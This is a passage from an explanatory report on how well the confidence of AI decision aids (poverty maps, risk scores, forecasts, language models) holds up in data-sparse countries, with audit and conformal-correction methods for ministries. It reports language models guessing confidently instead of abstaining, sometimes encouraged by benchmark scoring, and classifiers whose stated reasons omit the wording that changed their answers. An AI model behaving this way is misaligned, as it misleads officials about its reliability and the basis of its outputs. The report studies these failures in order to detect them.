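Almost every network became overconfident. The ranking of networks by calibration error on clean images had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking under level-3 cloud, so the clean test was almost no help in choosing between them. The satellite networks may have had larger errors because their internal representation of an image changed less as the image got worse, which gave the final layer little signal to lower its confidence. The evidence for this is only a correlation, and one satellite network, Panopticon,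 did not fit the pattern.

The usual remedies did little. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by one number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. The researchers chose that number using a calibration sample of 400 clean images. Under level-3 cloud, the satellite networks' calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging an ensemble of five final layers helped some networks but increased Prithvi's error under the heaviest cloud. A more elaborate final layer, a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Withholding answers for the least confident 10% of cases barely improved accuracy under severe cloud, because the networks had assigned high confidence to many wrong answers.

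Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners, new patient populations and new locations for wildlife cameras. Ensembles improved calibration both on data like the training data and under shift, and adapted foundation models did better than models trained from scratch. The results may differ because Roschewitz and colleagues retrained the foundation models for each task, whereas the five members of each ensemble in the cloud test shared one fixed network and so received the same misleading description of the image. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on data like the training data, so a ministry should ask for both figures.

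A cloudy image of a familiar place is also a milder change than a new country, so the cloud test provides no direct evidence about new countries. Lehmann and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, EarthShift, which tested geospatial models on places, sensors and periods absent from training. Performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent, and the models trained on satellite images were no more robust than the others. EarthShift did not measure calibration.

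### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

Tests of risk scores for individuals have the same gap. Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026), in *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, used DHS data on 68,856 children to predict anaemia from factors such as age, growth, household wealth and altitude. They compared logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, with XGBoost and LightGBM, which combine many decision trees, and TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables. The table gives results for six of the 16 countries. Each model was trained on other children from the country where it was tested.

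| Country | Children | Brier score, TabPFN | Calibration error, TabPFN | XGBoost | Logistic regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 | – | 0.203 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| DR Congo | 9,002 | 0.215 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Guatemala | 9,987 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Liberia | 2,048 | 0.199 | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.115 |
| Armenia | 1,313 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
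| Jordan | 4,209 | 0.210 | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.054 | 0.069 |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 3,437 | 0.228 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.091 |

TabPFN had the best averages, but it had the lowest calibration error in only nine of the 16 countries. Armenia had by far the best Brier score, partly because anaemia is less common there and rarer outcomes are easier to score well on. Yet all four models had irregular calibration curves there, probably partly by chance. With 250 children sorted into five equal groups, each with a true risk of 15%, even a perfectly calibrated model will show a calibration error of about 0.04.

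Jordan's figures look ordinary, but some models overestimated risk at the top of the scale in Jordan and the Kyrgyz Republic. An error confined to a few children with high predicted risk hardly changes the overall calibration error, but those may be the children a screening programme would call in.

The researchers also trained the models on 15 countries and tested them on the sixteenth. For this test they reported only the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen anaemic child above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most results fell modestly, to between 0.58 and 0.69. But in Bolivia, logistic regression dropped from 0.68 to 0.50, while XGBoost dropped only from 0.68 to 0.65. Altitude, one of the most important inputs, may be part of the reason. Logistic regression extends a straight line to altitudes where few of the training children lived,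 while XGBoost's decision trees level off. Missing data may also have contributed. Every child's record in Bolivia, Armenia and Jordan lacked at least one input, and the researchers filled such gaps with typical values from the training data.

Because the AUC depends only on order, this study gives a ministry in a country outside it a rough idea of how well such a model might rank that country's children, but doesn't show whether about 30% of the children assigned a 30% risk would have the predicted outcome.

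### Child deaths in a later survey

The population a model is applied to can also change within the same country. Fahim, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction*, used four surveys of Bangladesh from 2011 to 2022, covering 33,962 births and 1,290 deaths before the age of five. They asked how many children a programme would have to follow up to find one who died, if it chose the 10% with the highest predicted risk.

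The choice of test affected the results more than the choice of model. When the researchers mixed all four surveys and tested a small neural network on a random fifth of the births, it required 5.6 children per death. When they trained it on the 2011 and 2014 surveys and tested it on the 2022 survey, as a ministry would have to use it, it required 7.6. Training and testing within the 2022 survey alone gave 11.0. XGBoost and logistic regression gave similar results to the network in each test.

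In the 2022 test, the programme would have followed up 1,154 children and found 152 of the 355 deaths. A planner relying on the mixed test would have budgeted for about 850 children to find as many deaths. About two-thirds of that gap arose because deaths were rarer in 2022, at 3.1% of births against 3.8% in the mixed test, rather than because the model got worse with time. On births that appeared in both tests, the two versions of the network ranked children about equally well.

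Another reason the raw probabilities were far too high is that the researchers gave each death extra weight in training, because deaths were rare. If such weights make deaths and survivals count equally, a child with an average risk of 4% gets a probability of about 50%. Correcting the probabilities with the 2017 survey lowered the network's 2022 Brier score from 0.151 to 0.029, only slightly better than the 0.030 that a forecast of 3.1% for every child would have scored. With rare outcomes, an evaluator should always compare the Brier score with that of a constant forecast.

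### Forecasts of rain, hunger and conflict

Africa's rain gauge network is sparse and shrinking, which affects both the training and testing of AI weather models. Developers train them on reanalysis data, a reconstruction of past weather with known errors in African rainfall. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GenCast, GraphCast and FGN with the physical model of the European weather centre ECMWF. It scores the forecasts against three rainfall datasets that combine satellite and gauge data, because no single dataset is reliable enough to count as the truth.

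Their measure, the continuous ranked probability score, in effect applies the Brier score to every possible amount of rain and adds up the results. They split it into parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that only repeats the climate average, and discrimination is how much a forecast would improve on that score if it were perfectly calibrated. Suppose lower scores are better, the climate average scores 1.00, and an AI forecast scores 1.05 but would score 0.90 after recalibration. The AI forecast's miscalibration is 0.15 (1.05 − 0.90) and its discrimination is 0.10 (1.00 − 0.90). It contains useful information, but until it is recalibrated, a farmer or official would do better with the climate average.

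After the researchers recalibrated all the forecasts, the AI models scored about 5% better than the physical model at the median location. The AI models were better in wet regions, while the physical model was better in dry highlands, where its finer grid represents the effect of mountains more accurately. A weather office can therefore achieve the 5% gain only if it has good enough rainfall records to recalibrate the forecasts.

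Where reporting is poor, a conflict forecast can match the records and still understate the violence. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) calibrated prediction sets on each country's own past and found that the share containing the later events was quite close to the target for every forecast length it tested. But such tests compare forecasts with recorded events, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) points out that detailed local datasets may contain many violent incidents that the global ones lack.

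The label "calibrated" sometimes describes only an intention. In *CERES*, Pedersen (2026) presents a famine warning system whose full name begins with that word, but he states that it refers to a design goal and "not a demonstrated property". The system produces its intervals by recalculating the risk 2,000 times with slightly altered inputs, which measures how sensitive the formula is to those inputs. If the formula's weights, which Pedersen initially chose himself, are wrong, all 2,000 results share the error. He has promised to check every prediction publicly, which would in time provide evidence of whether the system is calibrated.

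### A coverage audit before use

Before relying on an aid, a ministry can find many of these problems by checking how well the training and test data cover its own population. The developer has to do most of this checking, so the contract should require it.

1. *List what the training data contain.* Count the cases from this country by region, year and type of settlement, and note any input that is missing here. A "national" survey can leave large gaps. Nigeria's most recent DHS at the time of the 2021 wealth map had visited only 13.8% of the country's wards.

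2. *Compare the inputs.* For each input, find the share of local cases that lie outside the range of nearly all the training cases. Then train a simple classifier to tell local cases from training cases. If it does little better than guessing, the inputs are similar. If it succeeds easily, the inputs it relies on show where the aid has to extrapolate. For images, the developer can measure how far the network's internal description of each local image is from the nearest training image. Lehmann and colleagues consider signals of this kind more promising than the model's own confidence.

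3. *Hold out whole countries.* Train the model without one country, test it there, and repeat this for every country in the data. A random split puts villages from the same district into both the training and the test set, so the model never faces an unfamiliar place. If the aid will make predictions for future years, hold out the latest survey as well. The test should copy the intended use, so a random split is reasonable if the ministry has a recent national survey and only wants to fill the gaps between surveyed villages, which is how Aiken and colleagues justified theirs. Ask for each country's result, since an average can hide a failure in the country most like one's own.

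4. *Report error by region and group.* For each group, give the number of test cases, the average error with its sign, and the interval coverage. For risk scores, compare the stated probabilities with the frequencies.

An invented audit of a wealth map with 90% intervals shows why the last step matters:

| Area | Test villages | Share of population | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital region | 400 | 20% | 95% |
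| Other towns | 300 | 20% | 92% |
| Farming areas | 250 | 35% | 84% |
| Pastoral north | 50 | 25% | 60% |

Across all 1,000 test villages, coverage is 89.6%, so the developer could truthfully report that the intervals work. But the test villages are concentrated around the capital. When areas are weighted by population, coverage is about 82%, and in the north four in ten intervals miss the true value. A sample of 50 villages is enough to reveal a failure that large but not a small one, because it could easily show anything from 82% to 98% if the true coverage were 90%. Where an area has no test cases, the audit should call the aid's confidence there untested and leave the cell empty.

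### Why more images are not enough

The second step of the audit needs only unlabelled data (inputs without known outcomes). Unlabelled data alone can't reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as the one in Nigeria's fast-growing cities, so the audit shouldn't stop at this step, even though satellite images are plentiful and surveys are expensive.

Suppose a country has 1,000 villages, 400 with metal roofs and 600 with thatch. In the countries used to train the model, 20% of metal-roofed villages and 70% of thatched villages were poor, so the model predicts 80 + 420 = 500 poor villages. But in this country, a charity has recently given metal roofs to many poor villages, and 60% of metal-roofed villages are poor. The true number is 240 + 420 = 660. The satellite images would show the same roofs in either case, so no analysis of them can determine which number is right.

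Statisticians can adjust a model with unlabelled data, but each method assumes that something has stayed the same. One method gives more weight to the training villages that resemble those in the new country, and assumes that a given kind of roof indicates the same risk of poverty everywhere. Another estimates a new poverty rate from the mix of roofs, and assumes that poor villages have the same mix everywhere. Both assumptions are false here, but both methods would still give 500, and nobody could detect the mistake from the images.

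A survey team could check whether the old relation between metal roofs and poverty still holds by visiting 20 randomly chosen metal-roofed villages. It should find about four poor villages if the share that are poor is still 20%, and about 12 if it has risen to 60%. A ministry that treats eight or more poor villages as a sign of change would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss a rise to 60% about 2% of the time.

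## Where the confidence of language models fails

A poverty map at least bases its estimate for an unsurveyed village on an image of that village. A language model may have learned nothing about a remote district, yet it can still give a precise figure for the district's child death rate in a fluent sentence. Statistical theory explains why this happens and which facts it affects most.

### Facts that appear only once

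Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that pretraining leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, even if every sentence in the collection is true. If 20% of the birthday facts in the collection appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

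The proof uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one statement is removed from the collection at random and treated as a new question, the rest of the collection lacks the answer only if the fact appeared once. The share of once-only statements therefore estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the collection doesn't contain. The text contains no clue to the answer to such a question, so the proof in the paper's supplement treats the true answer as if drawn at random after training ended. A guess among 365 possible birthdays will then almost always be wrong. The once-only facts themselves may cause no errors, since the model can memorise them, but their number indicates how many other facts are missing.

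Suppose the collection contains 1,000 statements of official figures about each of two countries. For the well-documented country, 50 figures appear 20 times each. None appears only once, so the collection probably includes nearly every figure that people ask about. For the data-sparse state, 200 figures appear three times each and 400 appear once. Those 400 make up 40% of the statements, so about 40% of new questions will concern figures that aren't in the collection. Even a model that has memorized the whole collection will get nearly all of those wrong if it never abstains.

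The full result is:

error rate ≥ once-only share − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays W is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third term, which allows for chance, is about 1.5 percentage points with 100 million examples and 12 with one million. With 1,000 training examples it exceeds 100 points, so the 40% in the example is an estimate, not a proven minimum.

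The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. For the answers that the model gives more than a certain probability, it is the difference between their total probability in the model and their frequency in the training text. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text also contains other answers. The minimum error rate therefore applies to a model that abstains at about the rate found in its training text. Later training can teach the model to abstain more, but most benchmarks reward guessing because they give no credit for abstaining.

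The theorem also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Officials in a data-sparse state ask about local figures far more often than the training text mentions them, so the model's error rate on their questions could be well above the minimum. But death rates follow more of a pattern than birthdays. A model can infer from a country's income and its neighbours that the rate is probably nearer 70 per 1,000 than 4. This makes absurd answers less likely, so the remaining errors are harder to spot.

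Four leading models of late 2025 were still overconfident after later training. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions, with scoring instructions that made answering worthwhile only above a 75% chance of being right. All four gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by abstaining every time. The questions tested general knowledge, so the models could be more or less overconfident about official statistics.

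### Nigerian statistics and African capitals

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models answer questions about official statistics. Native speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions on topics such as population, fertility and survey findings, and translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, which gave 1,500 answers per model. A model has a language problem if it answers correctly in English but not in Yoruba, while one that fails in every language probably lacks the fact.

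The table shows the percentage of correct answers about Nigeria. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 are small models that their developers had adapted to African languages.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
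| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLaS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

Missing facts lowered accuracy more than language did. In English, the eight models averaged 20% on questions about Nigeria, 49% on the UK and 50% on the US, and the best three scored between 66% and 79% on the two richer countries. Asking about Nigeria in Yoruba instead of English lowered accuracy by 9 points on average. Letting the models answer in English when the questions were in Nigerian languages changed average accuracy by less than 2 points, so trouble expressing the answer was not the only reason they failed.

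The 100 questions cover fewer than 100 independent facts, because 81 of the Nigerian answers come from one report, on the 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. The models got only 8.6% of those 81 right, but 60% of 11 questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for. Some of the gap between countries may also arise because the British and American answers are easier to guess. Eight of the UK questions and nine of the US ones concern water and sanitation, where the right answer is probably often close to 100%. That could explain at most 9 of the 30 points.

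Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, in English, on 6,689 questions covering all 54 African countries. It correctly answered 96% of the questions on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. Its overall score by country ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco.

An official trying out a decision aid will naturally begin with questions whose answers are easy to check, such as the capital, the president or a famous landmark. At 97% accuracy on such questions, the aid will answer all of the first ten correctly about three times in four. The official then has good reason to think the aid is reliable about the country, and asks for a mortality rate. The aid's answers on statistics are right about one time in four, but they are just as fluent. A fairer trial would use figures from the ministry's own latest survey report.

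The 26% measures accuracy, not calibration. The researchers never asked for a confidence figure and told the models to reply with the answer alone, and the grader counted refusals as errors. Claude Opus 5 might have flagged many of its wrong answers if the researchers had asked it to. The score also doesn't show how large the errors were. The grader accepted rounding but rejected materially different figures, and a death rate that is 5% too high would be good enough for some decisions.

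Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the models miss these figures because they are published mainly in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. This would fit the theory, since a number printed in one table is close to a fact that appears only once, but the study did not count how often each figure appears in any model's training data. It found no sign that the models were more accurate on old figures than on new ones, though this comparison rests on only three questions about the 2006 census.

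### Real figures for the wrong place or year

When a language model gives a wrong figure, it is sometimes a real figure that belongs to another place. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) examined how often this happens. The study used Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, because each state has its own income limits. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three of these limits in every state and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions, and asked each question twice. The models had no search tools and used little or no step-by-step reasoning.

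| Result | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 77% | 93% |
| Same wrong answer both times | 51 | 62 |
| Of these, matching any other state's figure | 37 | 47 |
| Still matching after removing the right state's own current and past figures | 10 | 25 |
| Still matching after removing every number in that state's records | 8 | 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave New York's limit for infants when asked about New Mexico. Many other answers that appeared to be another state's limit were old figures for the right state. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41% of the federal poverty level, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Old figures accounted for 12 of Claude's repeated errors and 13 of GPT's on parents' limits, which change every year in percentage terms.

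Even the stricter counts may include coincidences, since different states often have similar limits and Feng did not check figures from before 2018. The study does show that repetition is weak evidence of accuracy. A user who trusted every repeated answer would have accepted 51 wrong answers from one model and 62 from the other, more than two-fifths of all the repeated answers. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its answers almost automatically because Feng used a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output.

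This evidence applies to data-sparse states only by analogy, because American states are well documented, income limits differ from death rates, and the study tested neither model on other countries. But the same conditions exist elsewhere, since Demographic and Health Survey reports contain similar tables for dozens of countries and each new survey adds another set of figures. If a model gave the Dominican Republic's child death rate from before its recent fall, the answer would seem right to anyone who remembered the old figure.

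An auditor can look for the source of an aid's errors by comparing its wrong answers with the country's earlier figures and its neighbours' current ones. If most of the errors are old figures, the aid needs newer documents and should give a date with every number. If they match neither set, the aid is probably guessing and should abstain more often.

### Confidence outside English

Unlike these two studies, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured models' confidence. It covered more than 100 languages and eight families of openly available models, including LLaMA3, trained mainly on English, and Aya, designed for many languages. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. The table gives results for some of the languages.

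| Language | Accuracy, LLaMA3 | Calibration error, LLaMA3 | Accuracy, Aya | Calibration error, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 0.05 | 57% | 0.21 |
| French | 51% | 0.14 | 53% | 0.24 |
| Hindi | 40% | 0.28 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Swahili | 32% | 0.24 | 31% | 0.32 |
| Yoruba | 27% | 0.08 | 26% | 0.30 |
| Average outside English | 41% | 0.23 | 45% | 0.27 |

LLaMA3 was well calibrated only in English and was generally underconfident in other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language. The calibration error doesn't show whether a model is underconfident or overconfident, which matters to officials because underconfidence leads them to check correct answers, while overconfidence leads them to act on wrong ones.

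LLaMA3's low calibration error in Yoruba is misleading. It scored 27% on questions where random guessing would score 25%, and its confidence was fairly accurate only because it was also low. Like the base-rate aid in the measles example, it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Aya scored about the same but with far too much confidence, which is worse for anyone relying on it.

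Officials rarely see these internal probabilities, so a test of stated confidence is closer to their situation. Zhou and colleagues asked LLaMA3 open-ended questions and had it rate its own confidence from 1 to 9. The calibration error was 0.27 in English and averaged 0.41 in other languages. For mathematics problems, it was 0.13 in English and averaged 0.24 in other languages.

Training on more languages seems to help. Qwen2.5, trained on 29 languages, had a calibration error 0.05 higher outside English. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, the difference was under 0.02. Temperature scaling, which also failed on cloudy satellite images, didn't help LLaMA3 when the same correction was applied to every language. The average error was 0.22 before and 0.23 after. Reading the confidence from earlier layers of the network, chosen separately for each language, reduced the error to 0.06. This method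 requires a set of questions with known answers in each language and access to the model's internal calculations, which a ministry using a commercial model over the internet usually doesn't have.

Most of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), though a LLaMA model with 70 billion had a similar problem. Language may now be less of an obstacle for the largest models. In the NaijaFacts test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 were almost as accurate about the UK and the US in Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two-thirds of their accuracy. But accuracy can improve without better calibration, so a ministry that will use an aid in Hausa should test the aid's confidence in Hausa.

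### Reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon

Language models can also sort reports into categories, where the direction of their errors can matter as much as the number. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, gave models descriptions of 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. The descriptions came from ACLED, a project whose staff record and classify political violence around the world. Each model assigned each event to one of six categories, such as battle, protest or violence against civilians.

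The four general-purpose models had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about today's leading models. The researchers also built two specialised models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training existing ones on 81,104 African events from ACLED.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Cameroon battles labelled as violence against civilians | Cameroon violence against civilians labelled as battles |
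|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65% | 62% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 69% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 70% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76% | 66% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97% | 94% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97% | 96% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Every model did worse on Cameroon, so an office that tested an aid only on Nigerian events would overestimate how well it works in Cameroon. The errors also went mostly in one direction. Gemma labelled 62 of Cameroon's 339 battles as attacks on civilians but never labelled an attack on civilians as a battle. In a monthly report, those 62 events would inflate the number of attacks on civilians, which was actually 362. An overall accuracy or confidence figure would not reveal this bias.

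The specialised models' high scores may somewhat overstate their accuracy, because the same project produced the test and the descriptions and labels they were trained on. An office working from local radio transcripts or police reports will probably get less accurate results.

Muki and Owolabi also compared events involving state forces with events involving other armed groups. In Nigeria, all six models were 18 to 36 percentage points less likely to label a state force's action as violence against civilians. They treat this as bias, but most of the gap probably reflects real differences between the events. AfroConfliBERT was 97% accurate and still showed a gap of 31 points. Half the events involved state forces, so its 28 errors could account for at most about 6 of those points.

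A better test uses only events that ACLED classified as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 points less likely to recognise such violence when state forces were responsible, and OLMo was 12.5 points less likely. In Cameroon, OLMo was 9 points more likely to recognise it when state forces were responsible. In Nigeria, Llama more often wrongly attributed such violence to non-state groups, while in Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT more often wrongly attributed it to state forces. An official therefore can't correct for the bias with one rule, and has to measure it for each model in each country.

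Loaded wording also changed the general-purpose models' answers. Across all six models, adding "unprovoked" or "using excessive force" to a Nigerian description changed about 20% of the labels, compared with 4% for neutral additions. The paper also reports a 67% change after adding "violating human rights" in Cameroon, but this figure rests on only six cases. When an edit to a Cameroonian description changed a general-purpose model's label, the model's explanation mentioned the edit in only 8% to 18% of cases. A party to the conflict that writes many of the reports could therefore influence the statistics through its choice of words, and asking the models for reasons would seldom reveal it.

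The researchers also recalibrated the models' confidence, and estimated that people would still need to review about 47% of the Cameroonian cases to keep accuracy above 80%. This estimate must refer to the general-purpose models, since the specialised ones exceeded 80% without review. Leaving the other 53% or so to the model could still save an office a good deal of work, if the cases sent for review are the ones the model tends to get wrong.

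### What retrieval can add

If a model lacks a figure, the obvious remedy is to give it a document that contains it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages related to the question and the language model answers from them. Afolabi and colleagues expect this to help more with official statistics than further training on general text would.

Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *AfriEconQA*. They used a language model to write 4,138 questions from 204 World Bank reports on African economies, then tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4-pro, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 12B on 826 of the questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, mainly by how many words it shared with the correct answer. Without documents, the models scored between 0.22 and 0.36. With the five most relevant passages, all four improved substantially, but the best reached only 0.59.

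Most of the remaining difficulty is in finding the right passage, because economic reports repeat the same indicator for several countries and years and place past results beside forecasts and targets. In an October 2025 report, the World Bank projected that poverty in Burkina Faso fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 and would fall by another 3.3 points by 2025. An aid that answers "3.3 points" to a question about 2024 has found the right report, country and indicator but the wrong year. The 2.6-point figure is also a projection rather than a survey result, even though 2024 had ended before the report appeared.

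The search program in this test split the reports into passages of 1,000 characters, and a passage that short can easily omit the heading that names the country or year. A better search program, or a model that reads the whole report, might do better. Even with retrieval, a model can still guess when the search fails. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, points out that the usual grading rewards guessing after a failed search too.

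High confidence that a decision aid has copied a figure correctly doesn't show that the figure is still accurate, and a search can't find a newer one if nobody has measured it. For example, an aid that retrieves Cameroon's 2005 census and reports "17.5 million" has quoted its source correctly. But if the World Bank's estimate is right, a ministry that takes this as the current population will plan for about 12 million people too few.

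For each retrieved figure, the aid should give the place and year it refers to, indicate whether it is a measurement or a projection, and cite the source document so that the official can check it. If the latest measurement is too old for the decision, the aid should give it with its date and state that it has no current figure. Where official sources disagree, as they do about Papua New Guinea's population, the aid should show the conflicting figures rather than only the one the search ranked first.

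## Correcting confidence with a small local sample, and abstaining

A ministry whose decision aid is overconfident can often correct it without a new model. The ministry measures the true values in a few dozen local cases, checks how far off the aid's estimates were, and uses those errors to adjust all later intervals. Where the corrected intervals are still too wide to settle a decision, the aid can abstain and the ministry can send someone to measure.

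### Fifty villages and the 46th error

Suppose a wealth map comes with intervals that should contain 90% of true scores, but nobody knows whether they do so in this country. A survey team measures wealth in 50 randomly chosen villages, which form the local calibration sample. The developer must not train the model on them, because a model's errors on its own training cases are usually too small. An analyst then corrects the intervals by split conformal prediction:

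1. For each village, find how far the measured score lies outside the aid's interval. If the interval is 30 to 50 and the score is 57, the error is 7. A score of 45 lies 5 points inside, so the error is −5.
2. Sort the 50 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 46th.
4. Move both ends of every interval in the country outward by that amount. If the 46th error is 6, an interval of 30 to 50 becomes 24 to 56. If it is negative, the intervals were too wide and the analyst narrows them.

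The rank, 46, is 51 × 0.9 rounded up. *Design-based conformal prediction* (Wieczorek, 2023) explains why this works. If swapping a new village with any of the 50 surveyed ones would not change the statistics, its error is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The new village therefore has a 46 in 51 chance, or 90.2%, of an error no larger than the 46th, which puts its true score inside the widened interval.

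This reasoning holds for any model, although the intervals will be wide if the model is bad. It does assume that the villages are interchangeable in this way, which statisticians call exchangeability. The guarantee fails if the team visits only villages near a paved road, or if it measures wealth before a drought and the ministry uses the map afterwards.

A 90% interval also requires at least nine calibration cases, and a 95% interval requires at least 19. With eight cases, the rule for a 90% interval selects the ninth-smallest error, but there are only eight errors.

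### What 50 cases buy

The 90% is an average over all the samples the team could have drawn, but the team draws only one. If it happens to visit villages where the aid does unusually well, the 46th error will be too small and intervals across the country will be too narrow until the next survey.

The size of this risk follows from the ranks alone. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) gives the formula: with n cases and rank k, the true interval coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For a 90% target, this gives:

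| Calibration cases | Error to use | Average coverage | Standard deviation, in points | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 90.9% | 8.3 | 20% |
| 50 | 46th | 90.2% | 4.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 | 6% |
| 200 | 181st | 90.0% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 451st | 90.0% | 1.3 | under 0.1% |

Correcting with a sample of 50 villages will give a true coverage between 86% and 94% about two times in three. Halving that spread takes roughly four times as many villages, so the first hundred reduce it the most.

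In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they calibrated a model that classifies tissue in microscope images. When they used calibration samples of 10 images, 19% of the samples gave coverage below 85%, and the shortfall disappeared only with 200 images. They point out that the usual guarantee applies to a hospital that recalibrates with fresh cases before every round of use, while real hospitals calibrate once or rarely. Ministries will probably also calibrate once or rarely.

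*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes guarantees about the one sample the user has. A simple way to get more protection of this kind is to base the intervals on a larger error from that sample. With 50 cases, using the 47th smallest error instead of the 46th cuts the chance that coverage falls below 85% from 11% to under 5%, but makes the intervals somewhat wider.

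### Clusters and weights

Survey teams save on travel by visiting several villages in one district. Neighbouring villages often have similar roofs, soil and markets, so an aid that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the others in the same direction. If errors within a district have a correlation of 0.3, sampling ten villages in each of five districts gives about as much information as sampling 14 independent villages. The standard survey formula gives this figure by dividing the 50 villages by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

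One remedy Wieczorek describes is to keep a single random village from each district, which makes the sample exchangeable with a random village from a new district. Here that would discard all but five villages, too few for a 90% interval. With many districts, an analyst can repeat the draw and combine the results. This guarantees only 80% coverage for a 90% target, but in practice coverage is usually close to 90%. It is better to spread the 50 visits over as many districts as the travel budget allows.

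Each case is one unit that the aid makes a prediction about. If an aid predicts the average wealth of a neighbourhood, 25 interviews in each of 50 neighbourhoods make 50 cases, not 1,250.

Many surveys deliberately visit some areas more often than others. The analyst should then weight each error by the number of villages it represents before finding the cut-off. Wieczorek proves that the guarantee still holds with this weighting for a simple design with known selection probabilities. National surveys combine unequal probabilities with regional quotas and clusters. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the proof only to simplified versions of such designs, because a full treatment is mathematically intractable.

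### An average, not a promise to each village

As in the earlier audit of a wealth map, good national coverage can hide a region where many intervals miss, and conformal prediction does not prevent this. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) calibrated a model that lists possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The lists contained the right diagnosis as often as promised overall, but more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

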